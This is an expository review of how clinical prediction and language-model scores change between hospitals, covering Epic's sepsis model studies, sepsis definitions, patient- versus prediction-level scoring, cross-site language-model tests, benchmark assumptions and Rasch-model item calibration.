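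All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before using it. The columns therefore describe four AI models with a common design, and the differences between them mix the effects of patients, records and tuning. Even after tuning, there was a gap of 0.10 in AUROC between sites. Nobody ran the untuned model at these sites, so it is unclear whether tuning narrowed the gap.

The comparison between versions has a similar problem. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently on the same encounters, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, but it differs from version 1 in its algorithm, the changes Epic made after criticism of version 1, and local tuning, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

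Version 2 may also have had an advantage because it was live. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture order and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, what would have been a false alarm can count as a correct prediction. Version 1 ran silently, so it could not affect its own score this way. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live use could have inflated accuracy, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small.

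**Why the sites differed.** Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a stay. The two sites where most cases began in the emergency department had the higher AUROCs. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. This is another plausible case-mix explanation, but with only four sites, the data can't separate the effect of when sepsis began from the other ways referral centres differ.

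How quickly the laboratory returned blood counts also mattered. Epic advises against relying on a score from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 was thus calculated without nearly a third of its sepsis cases, in which the model could give no reliable warning. A buyer who compared only AUROCs would miss this difference between the hospitals.

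MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but only one in five of its alerts was correct, compared with about one in four in Oregon, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. At Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

A score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk, and it does not mean the same thing at every site. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore end up with a very different alert system, even if the two AUROCs matched. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends 25 as a threshold for a first evaluation of version 2. At Michigan, where it took a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer. At the other three sites, it would have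 caught more than 60%, with more false alarms.

### One set of predictions, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference answer by marking the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston, from March to August 2024. The hospitals had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not affect care.

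| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Every row uses the same patients and predictions, so the 0.09 range in AUROC comes entirely from differences in the definition. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth.

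The hospitals had trained the model on the Sepsis-3 definition, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Its PR-AUC was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because PR-AUC rises when the condition is more common.

The definitions also differ on when sepsis starts. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival for the Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours for SEP-1. Only scores from before onset count towards the encounter's result, so a later onset leaves more time for test results to reach the model. This may be part of the reason the AUROCs rise in the same order as the onset times.

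Using the same named definition of sepsis doesn't make two studies comparable. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both say they used Sepsis-3. Wong's group required at least two doses of antibiotics and a two-point rise on a full organ-failure score. Tuttle's group required an antibiotic order and a two-point rise on the short bedside version of that score, which uses fewer measurements.

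### Patients sent home and patients admitted

In the Boston data, AUROC depended heavily on which patients the researchers included. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.92 for patients sent home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted through it. AUROC varied much less by type of hospital, with 0.88 at academic centres, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest rural hospitals.

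The overall AUROC of 0.89 seems surprisingly high next to 0.75, since about three quarters of the sepsis cases were in patients admitted through the emergency department. But an AUROC is calculated from pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and about 70% of the patients without sepsis were people whom the emergency department sent home. In roughly half of all pairs, then, the model had the easy task of ranking a patient with sepsis who was ill enough to be admitted above someone who was well enough to leave. A ward doctor has to compare admitted patients with each other, which is harder, and the relevant figure for that is much closer to 0.75.

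The same gradient appears when Dutta and colleagues group predictions by where the patient was at the time. For sepsis within the next eight hours, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Borges-Sa and colleagues, whose Mallorca detector also did worst in critical care, found that 58 of 61 clinical variables differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis in the emergency department, compared with only 23 in intensive care. Smaller units yield fewer significant differences, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Performance dropped more for simple bedside scores than for the machine learning model. One of these scores, NEWS, fell from an AUROC of 0.79 in the emergency department to 0.46 in critical care, slightly worse than guessing.

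The eleven results that Patel and colleagues pooled for version 1 of Epic's model all came from hospital inpatients. The later tests of version 2 included emergency visits, most of which end with the patient going home. Some of the rise from 0.65 to between 0.82 and 0.92 therefore probably comes from easier pairs, not from improvements to the model. Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both versions on the same encounters, and version 2 still scored higher at every hospital.

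### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces dozens or hundreds of scores per patient, and researchers have to decide how to turn them into one result. Tuttle and colleagues tried two methods on the same data and got AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62. The data cover 31,951 encounters from August to October 2024 at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where version 2 was running silently and without local tuning.

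The patient-level analysis, which produced the 0.86, uses one score per encounter. That score is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else.

The prediction-level analysis starts two hours after admission. Every hour, it takes each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis begins in the next eight. It computes an AUROC for each hour and averages them, giving more weight to hours with more patients, which produced the 0.62.

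| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's performance. If a patient develops sepsis on day four, the method ignores false alarms on days one and two because it counts only the last eight hours. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), which leaves little time for a false alarm. Like the Mallorca test, the method also selects its data after the fact, based on when sepsis occurred.

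Case mix probably contributes as well. An hour-by-hour analysis compares only patients still in the hospital at the same hour. By the second day, most people with minor complaints have gone home, and the model has to distinguish between patients who are all fairly ill.

But the drop of 0.24 is unusually large. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, scoring by prediction with a four-hour window lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 by prediction and 0.89 by encounter. Local tuning could account for some of the difference, and so could the method of averaging. Those two studies calculate one AUROC from all predictions together, which raises the AUROC of a model that gives high scores early in the stay, when most sepsis occurs. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours, and the share of predictions above the threshold fell from 13.6% in the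 first two hours to under 3% afterwards. Averaging separate hourly AUROCs removes that advantage. Because studies calculate "prediction-level AUROC" in different ways, it is not a single standard for comparing hospitals.

The choice between the two methods depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list once per stay, the patient-level result is relevant, although the eight-hour window still makes it optimistic. The 4% figure is the relevant one if each high score interrupts a nurse.

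Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it first fires, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the later, correct alert. Two hospitals with different muting rules can therefore get different results from the same AI model.

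A model's test score also depends on the length of the prediction window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. When only sepsis within six hours after an alert counted, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. When sepsis at any time in the stay counted, the same 7,183 alerts gave a sensitivity of 41.5% and a positive predictive value of 31.4%. But the longer window also counts alerts that came too late as correct. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis came first.

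### Predictions made before treatment

A sepsis model that alerts late may add little to what clinicians already suspect. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's score reflected the doctor's judgement. Dutta and colleagues cite a test by Kamran and colleagues on University of Michigan patients. When they counted only predictions made before treatment began, Kamran and colleagues found that the AUROC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

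Relying on staff orders is a weakness in transfer too, because hospitals differ in when and how often staff place them.

Version 2 does better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off forward to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In Boston, cutting off predictions at the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparently early predictions there may still come after a clinician has become concerned.

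### Models for other outcomes and other countries

The Epic Deterioration Index predicts whether a patient will die on a ward or have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Its average performance was close to its performance at Epic's own three sites. Patel and colleagues pooled 15 results covering 542,983 encounters and got an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's sites. The AUROC was 0.83 at both the University of Michigan and Hurley Medical Center, which serve very different patients. One possible reason is that hospitals are less likely to disagree about whether a patient died or moved to intensive care than about whether a patient had sepsis.

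Even when the index's average score holds up, its score at a single hospital can be lower. Among seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. A buyer who expected 0.80 would have been about right for the system as a whole, but 0.08 too high for the hospital where the index scored lowest.

Sepsis models can transfer too. Duke University Hospital put a model called Sepsis Watch into routine use in its emergency department, and researchers later tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the test covered 205,005 encounters. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, another review, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong and such results as still uncommon. However, both Duke's use of the model and the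 Summa test were in emergency departments, the setting where Epic's model also did best.

The distance between hospitals is a poor guide to how much a model's score will change. A different patient group at the same institution can lower the score far more than a move to another country. Epic's model for unplanned readmission had an AUROC of 0.73 at Epic's own test site and 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. At three Duke hospitals, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76, but it scored only 0.51 among 467 Duke patients who were receiving antibiotics by drip after leaving hospital.

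A model that predicts perinatal death (the death of a baby around the time of birth) failed almost completely when it was tested in Ghana. *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* reports its results for 543 women there, 87 of whom lost a baby before leaving hospital. The AUROC was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.59). The predicted risks were also far too low. On average, the actual odds of death were about three times the predicted odds.

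The researchers list several possible causes, including differences in patients, clinical care and data collection, missing predictors, and flaws in how the developers built the model. The results don't show which of these were responsible, but they do show that the problem wasn't only that deaths were more common in Ghana. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by the same factor could have corrected for that, but it wouldn't have changed how the model ranked patients by risk, which was close to random.

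## Language models across hospitals and from test to use

Several studies published in 2026 moved language models from one hospital to another, much as other researchers had moved sepsis predictors. Most of them report F1, a single score that combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

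F1 lies between precision and recall, closer to the lower one. It does not count correct negatives, so it is more informative than accuracy for a task such as diagnosis coding, where an AI model picks a few codes per patient out of thousands.

### Diagnosis coding at two hospitals in Taiwan

Hospitals give each stay a set of standard diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM...*, trained nine AI models to assign these codes, using 100,656 discharge summaries from a university hospital in Kaohsiung. They then tested the AI models, without retraining, on 10,688 later summaries from the same hospital and on summaries from a hospital in Taitung. These are the F1 scores over all codes for five of the nine:

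| AI model | Kaohsiung, held-out records, 2019–21 | Kaohsiung, late 2024 | Taitung, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.620 |
| Mistral | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.618 |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.356 |
| BiGRU | 0.571 | 0.501 | 0.184 |
| HAN | 0.526 | 0.222 | 0.197 |

The first three are language models, and BiGRU and HAN are older kinds of neural network. In Kaohsiung in 2024, 78% of the codes Mistral assigned were correct, and it found 70% of the correct codes. In Taitung the figures were 67% and 57%.

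Mistral may have scored lower in Taitung because the records there differ in content. Both hospitals divide their summaries into standard sections, but over half of Kaohsiung's summaries had all five main sections. Taitung's usually had only the diagnosis, medical history and course of treatment, and far fewer included an operation note or a pathology report. The hospitals also differed in which groups of diagnoses were most common. If their coders have different habits as well, some of the "errors" in Taitung are disagreements between coders. The age of the records can't explain the lower score, because Taitung's records are closer in time to the training data than Kaohsiung's 2024 records.

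The 2024 score from Kaohsiung may be slightly too high. Coders there were using three of the AI models at the time, and when a coder accepts a doubtful suggestion, it becomes part of the reference answer. But Mistral also scored 0.760 on the older held-out records, so the gap doesn't depend on this possible inflation.

A test limited to common diagnoses can miss most of the drop in a model's performance between hospitals. Across all diagnosis codes, BERT, an early language model, had a precision of 0.88 in Kaohsiung and 0.14 in Taitung. On the 50 most common codes, its precision fell only from 0.88 to 0.81.

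### Lost training or harder cases

When an AI model scores lower at a second hospital, the possible causes depend on whether it was trained on the first hospital's records. A model trained on hospital A's records may have learned A's templates, abbreviations and coding habits, which don't help at hospital B. A general model that never saw A's records didn't learn those habits, so if it does worse at B, then B's cases are harder for it, B's staff label them differently, or B's text is less like the text it was originally trained on.

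In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted patients' online enquiries in China into eight categories, such as renewing a prescription or explaining a test result. They trained MacBERT, a small language model, on enquiries to one hospital in Guangdong. They compared it with two larger language models that had no training on the task, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II. All three then sorted 497 enquiries from a nationwide consultation website.

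| AI model | Trained on the task | F1 at the hospital | F1 on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT | Yes | 0.680 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| HuatuoGPT-II | No | 0.595 | 0.390 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II on the website, but the 0.390 in its results table fits the reported confidence interval.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that untrained language models are brittle when the setting changes. Another possibility is that the website's enquiries were harder to sort. The F1 here is an average over the eight categories, weighted by how common each is, and the mix of categories differed between the two sources. At the hospital, MacBERT's F1 was 0.79 for explaining test results but 0.37 for follow-up after a diagnosis, so a change of mix alone could change the average a lot. Either way, MacBERT lost about 10 points on the website's enquiries, while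 the untrained models lost about 20, which suggests that much of what MacBERT learned at the hospital was useful elsewhere.

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pakistan, tested how well AI models mark the phrases in clinical notes that name a problem, a test or a treatment. The trained models scored lower on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital than on US notes. GatorTron, a clinical language model trained on US notes, fell from an F1 of 0.838 on US notes to 0.580 on the Pakistani ones. GPT-3.5, which had no training on either set, rose from 0.767 to 0.910. These models are old and their scores are out of date, but GPT-3.5's rise shows that the Pakistani notes weren't harder for every model, so GatorTron's fall probably came largely from its training.

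However, the two AI models' F1 scores may not be comparable. GPT-3.5's reported recall equals its accuracy in every test, which happens when researchers average recall over all labels in proportion to their frequency. GatorTron's recall and accuracy differ, so the researchers probably used another formula to calculate its recall. Whether each model's score rose or fell is safer evidence than the claim that GPT-3.5 beat GatorTron in Pakistan.

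#### Training a second copy at the new site

A more direct way to separate the two causes is to train a second copy of the AI model at the new site. Write $f_A$ for the copy trained at site A and $f_B$ for the copy trained at site B. Then

$$S_A(f_A)-S_B(f_A) = \underbrace{[\,S_A(f_A)-S_B(f_B)\,]}_{\text{harder or different cases}} + \underbrace{[\,S_B(f_B)-S_B(f_A)\,]}_{\text{training elsewhere}}.$$

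The first bracket compares two AI models that each had local training, so it mostly measures the difference between the sites. The second bracket compares two copies of a model on the same cases.

*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Australia. The system looks for self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, screens every note, then extracts evidence from those it flags. A simple regression, the only part that needs local training, uses the note and the evidence to make the final decision. The researchers trained the regression at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where the system's PR-AUC was 0.887. It was 0.884 at Latrobe Regional, a hospital serving a largely rural area, and 0.816 at Sunshine Hospital, in Melbourne's western suburbs.

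Retraining the regression on Sunshine's own notes raised that figure only to 0.824. GatorTron, by contrast, recovered most of its loss after training on Pakistani notes. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, by Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026), allows the same calculation for an AI model that writes reports on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The researchers trained one copy at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and another at Massachusetts General Hospital, and tested both at Massachusetts General. They scored the reports with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a report shares with the doctor's report.

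| Move | Measure | Home score | Score after the move | Score with training at the new site | Lost to different cases | Lost to training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, US to Pakistan | F1 | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 | 0.056 | 0.202 |
| Self-harm system, Royal Melbourne to Sunshine | PR-AUC | 0.887 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| EEG reports, Brigham to Massachusetts General | ROUGE-1 | 0.641 | 0.359 | 0.557 | 0.084 | 0.198 |

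Training elsewhere accounts for 78% of the loss in Pakistan, 70% in Boston and 11% at Sunshine. These percentages are rough, because a local copy trained on little data is a weak comparison. Sunshine's training set had 644 cases of self-harm, compared with 1,082 in Royal Melbourne's, so the 11% may be too low.

Sunshine's notes seem to have been harder to judge. Self-harm was a little rarer there (1.06% of notes, against 1.37%), which alone would have lowered precision from 0.84 to about 0.80. Precision fell further, to 0.71, because false alarms rose from about 2 to nearly 4 per 1,000 notes without self-harm. Chen and colleagues read some of these false alarms and found overdoses with documented suicidal intent that the reference labels counted as negative. In those cases, the labels may be wrong rather than the AI model. AUROC was 0.985 at both hospitals, so a buyer who looked only at AUROC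 would have missed the drop in precision.

### How the choice of metric changes the loss

Free text has no single correct wording, so how far a model's score drops depends heavily on how researchers compare two texts. For the EEG reports, the copy trained at Brigham scored 36% lower than the copy trained at Massachusetts General on ROUGE-1, which compares exact words. It scored only 8% lower (0.802 against 0.870) on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings.

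Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that the transferred AI model kept much of the content and lost mainly the house style. This is plausible because Massachusetts General's reports have more sections and cover more types of visit. But a percentage fall in BERTScore is only meaningful if we know the lowest score to expect, which is high for this measure. The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B, a general language model that received the patient's history but no EEG.

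| AI model, tested at Massachusetts General | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at Massachusetts General | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| Trained at Brigham | 0.359 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-4B, without the EEG | 0.304 | 0.798 |

On BERTScore, the transferred AI model barely beat Qwen3-4B, a language model that was guessing from the history. It kept only about a twentieth of the local copy's advantage over Qwen3-4B on that metric, compared with about a fifth on ROUGE-1. By this comparison, the loss was larger on BERTScore, even though BERTScore fell by a smaller percentage.

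Neither metric measures whether a report is medically correct. Writing "left" instead of "right" changes one word out of many, but it puts the abnormality on the wrong side of the brain.

### Whether rankings hold

In Taiwan, the top ranking was steadier than the scores, with BioMistral first at both hospitals. BiGRU and HAN swapped places, with BiGRU ahead by 0.501 to 0.222 in Kaohsiung and behind by 0.184 to 0.197 in Taitung. This reversal matters little in practice because both scored so poorly in Taitung that no buyer would have chosen either.

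A bigger risk is that two AI models can score about the same at the hospital where they were developed but differ at another. At Royal Melbourne, the self-harm system had a PR-AUC of 0.887, almost the same as the 0.880 for ClinicalBERT, an older language model that the researchers trained on the notes alone. At Sunshine, the self-harm system scored 0.816 and ClinicalBERT scored 0.737. Burkhart and colleagues' intensive care predictors showed the same pattern.

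The broadest comparison of rankings, *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has language models play doctor to simulated patients, each built from a medical record. The model asks questions one at a time, then summarises the case, gives a diagnosis and proposes treatment. An automated marker deducts points for specified failures, such as asking the same question twice. The main dataset covers 437 intensive care patients. Eleven models also took two smaller tests, one based on published case reports and the other on records of psychological counselling inpatients.

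| AI model | Intensive care | Case reports | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.70 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.60 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.46 |

Scores are out of 5, and the table omits three AI models from the middle and lower ranks. GPT-5.5 came first on all three datasets. GPT-5 was second on two datasets and fourth on the third, and Qwen3.5 ranged from second to fifth. The rank correlation with the intensive care results across all eleven models is 0.94 for the case reports and 0.85 for the counselling records (1 would mean an identical order). Many of the gaps between scores are only a few hundredths of a point, so some changes in rank were to be expected.

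This is good evidence that a ranking can hold when the cases change. It is weaker evidence that a ranking can hold at a different hospital, because the simulated patients and the marker worked the same way on all three datasets. Real hospitals also differ in who writes the questions and who judges the answers.

Some models' positions also reversed on particular skills, which the overall ranking doesn't show. With the counselling patients, GPT-5.5 had the lowest score of all eleven models for covering the information a doctor should ask about (1.44). GPT-4o had the highest (2.91), although it came last overall. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a hospital that wanted an AI model to take patient histories.

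The researchers ran Claude 4.0 Sonnet on the first test but not the others, because they lost access to it. A hospital that wants to repeat a published test on its own patients may also find that the AI model is no longer available.

### From correct answers to people's decisions

All of these scores compare an AI model's output with a reference answer. In use, a person also has to describe the problem, read the reply and decide what to do. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, language models working alone from complete, doctor-written descriptions identified the patient's condition in 95% of cases, but members of the public using the same models identified it in only 34%, no better than people who did not use them.

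The trial also tested decisions about what the patient should do next, such as stay at home or go to hospital. The language models scored 56% alone and 44% with people using them. This gap is much smaller, partly because the models' score alone was much lower.

The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, so the 34% is not an estimate for today's AI models. Newer models still gather information poorly, at least from simulated patients. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 failed to ask about past medical history in 93% of consultations and failed to follow up uncertain answers in 90%. Its diagnosis score rose from 3.55 to 3.81 in the 190 consultations where every AI model had collected enough information. Those cases may also have been easier, so better questioning may not explain the whole rise.

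#### Splitting the gap

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 61-point gap in the trial by dropping the benchmark's assumptions one at a time.

| Step | Correct afterwards | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, with full information | 95% | |
| Patients write the question, in a single message | 83% | 12 |
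| Patients and the AI model have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The patient, not the AI model, gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses come from what the researchers call task assumptions, which concern the conversation itself. Anyone with a sample of real conversations can check these assumptions by comparing the messages and replies with those in the benchmark. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, which concern what happens after the conversation. One is that people will follow the AI model's advice. Conversations alone can't show whether they do, so somebody has to observe what users decide.

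The split depends on the order of the steps. Swapping the first two could change the 12 and 19 points, but not their total of 31. Moving the last step to the front could also change the total. In conversation, the AI models were right 64% of the time and the users 34%, so users gave a little over half as many correct answers. If the same proportion had held when the AI models were 95% correct, users would have scored about 50%. The part due to users would then be about 45 points instead of 30, leaving about 16 for wording and conversation. Raman and colleagues treat the split as a rough guide to which assumptions most need testing, and they warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

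They also say that better benchmarks could close about half of the gap. A benchmark with patient-written questions and real conversations would have scored the AI models at 64% instead of 95%. That forecast would have been more accurate, but it would not have helped users. To raise the 34%, developers would have to improve the AI model or the way people use it.

A model's good test score can mislead even when the users are professionals. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers had help from a language model. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but they got no better at giving medical tests to the patients who needed them.

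Dai and colleagues ran a 13-week randomised trial in Taiwan in which ten professional coders worked with different AI models, or none, in different weeks. All three models saved time. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most on average, even though its F1 of 0.528 was far below BioMistral's 0.754, the highest of the three. The coders were more satisfied with BioMistral. With only ten coders the result is tentative, but here a hospital choosing by F1 would pick a different product from one choosing by time saved.

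### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose a form, the BenchmarkCard, on which the designers of a benchmark state its assumptions. A hospital then adds a column saying whether each one holds for its own intended use. Their worked example uses the benchmark from the trial by Bean and colleagues:

| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own questions |
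| Do the cases contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients leave things out |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | No |
| Is the AI model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the score measure? | How often the AI model is right | No, the result depends on what users do |

A hospital choosing among several benchmarks can rely most on the one whose assumptions are closest to its own use. If none is close, the cards at least show this. The example has no questions about which hospital the cases came from or how ill the patients were, so a buyer worried about whether scores transfer between sites would have to add them. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards improve decisions.

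The second proposal, staged evaluation, puts the cheap checks before the expensive ones:

1. Compare the BenchmarkCard with the intended use.
2. Collect a sample of real questions and conversations.
3. Measure how far the score drops on them, and improve the AI model if the drop is large.
4. Decide which outcome assumptions matter most and lack evidence.
5. Test those with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

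The third step would have revealed the AI models' fall from 95% to 64% before the trial began. The fifth would have measured how often people follow the models' advice. If nearly everyone did, the quality of the advice would be a fair measure of the quality of the decisions. If not, the hospital would have to score the decisions directly or change the set-up, for example by adding reminders.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that testing the task assumptions takes only a few samples from the place of use. A few samples are enough to detect a large drop, but not a moderate one. With 30 doctor-written and 30 patient-written questions, the margin of error on a difference like 95% against 83% is about 16 points either way, so a hospital could easily miss the drop. With 100 of each, the margin is about 9 points, and the hospital would detect a drop of that size most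 of the time.

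## Separating a model's ability from the difficulty of the test

Whether an AI model gets a case right depends on how good the model is and how hard the case is. Item response theory represents each with a number. According to Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, Frederic Lord observed in 1953 that an exam candidate's score depends on the test but their ability does not.

### The Rasch model

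The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(y=1\mid\theta,z)=\sigma(\theta-z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the AI model's ability, $z$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two matters. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If its ability is 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The unit is the logit, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The zero point is a convention, so an ability of 2 is not "twice" an ability of 1. Some AI models always give the same output for the same case. For them, 88% means the share of cases at that difficulty that they get right.

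Suppose all of hospital A's cases have difficulty −1 and all of hospital B's have difficulty +1. AI model $f$ has ability 1.0 and AI model $g$ has ability 1.5.

| AI model | Ability | Expected score at A | Expected score at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1.0 | 88% | 50% |
| $g$ | 1.5 | 92% | 62% |

Model $g$ would beat $f$ at either hospital, by about 4 points on A's cases. But if A has tested only $f$ and B has tested only $g$, the published scores are 88% and 62%. Model $f$ then seems to lead by 26 points because A's easier cases raise scores by about 30 points.

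AI model $g$ outscores $f$ by 4 percentage points at A and 12 at B, but its odds of being right are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times $f$'s on every case, however difficult. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains that this constant ratio makes it possible to compare AI models that answered different items, provided the Rasch model fits the data.

When all the AI models answer the same items, the Rasch model puts them in the same order as their number of correct answers, so it can change the ranking only if they took different tests.

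### Item calibration

The comparison above works only if somebody knows that A's cases are at −1 and B's are at +1. Item calibration estimates the difficulties from the answers of past AI models. The input is a response matrix with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. The entry $y_{ij}$ is 1 if AI model $i$ got item $j$ right and 0 if it didn't, and blanks are allowed. The probability of the whole matrix is

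$$L(\theta,z)=\prod_{i,j\ \text{answered}}\sigma(\theta_i-z_j)^{\,y_{ij}}\,[1-\sigma(\theta_i-z_j)]^{\,1-y_{ij}}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the model's ability and the questions' difficulty, knowing whether one answer is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Ten questions about the same patient's notes would probably break this assumption, because one misreading could make several answers wrong. The standard errors would then be too small.

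One could search for the abilities and difficulties that maximise $L$ together. The trouble is that every extra AI model brings an extra ability to estimate from its own limited answers, and the errors leak into the difficulties. Adding more AI models doesn't remove this bias, though Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, describes it as small for tests of more than 100 items. The usual alternative treats the past AI models as a sample from a population, with abilities that follow a standard normal curve $\phi(\theta)$, and averages over the possible abilities:

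$$L(z)=\prod_i\int\Big[\prod_j\sigma(\theta-z_j)^{\,y_{ij}}\,[1-\sigma(\theta-z_j)]^{\,1-y_{ij}}\Big]\phi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Expectation-maximisation (EM) finds the difficulties that maximise this. It starts from guesses and alternates between two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Using the current difficulties, work out how probable each level of ability is for each past AI model, given its answers.
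2. **Maximisation.** Keep those probabilities and choose each item's difficulty so that the expected number of correct answers to it equals the actual number.

The steps repeat until the difficulties stop changing. The tutorial *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM* calls the result of the first step "artificial data". Nobody can observe abilities, so the method uses estimates of how many test takers are at each ability level instead.

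Suppose 40 past AI models, with abilities spread along the standard normal curve, answered an item and 10 got it right. If the current estimate of the item's difficulty is 0, the Rasch model predicts about 20 correct answers, so the second step raises the estimate. It ends up at about 1.3.

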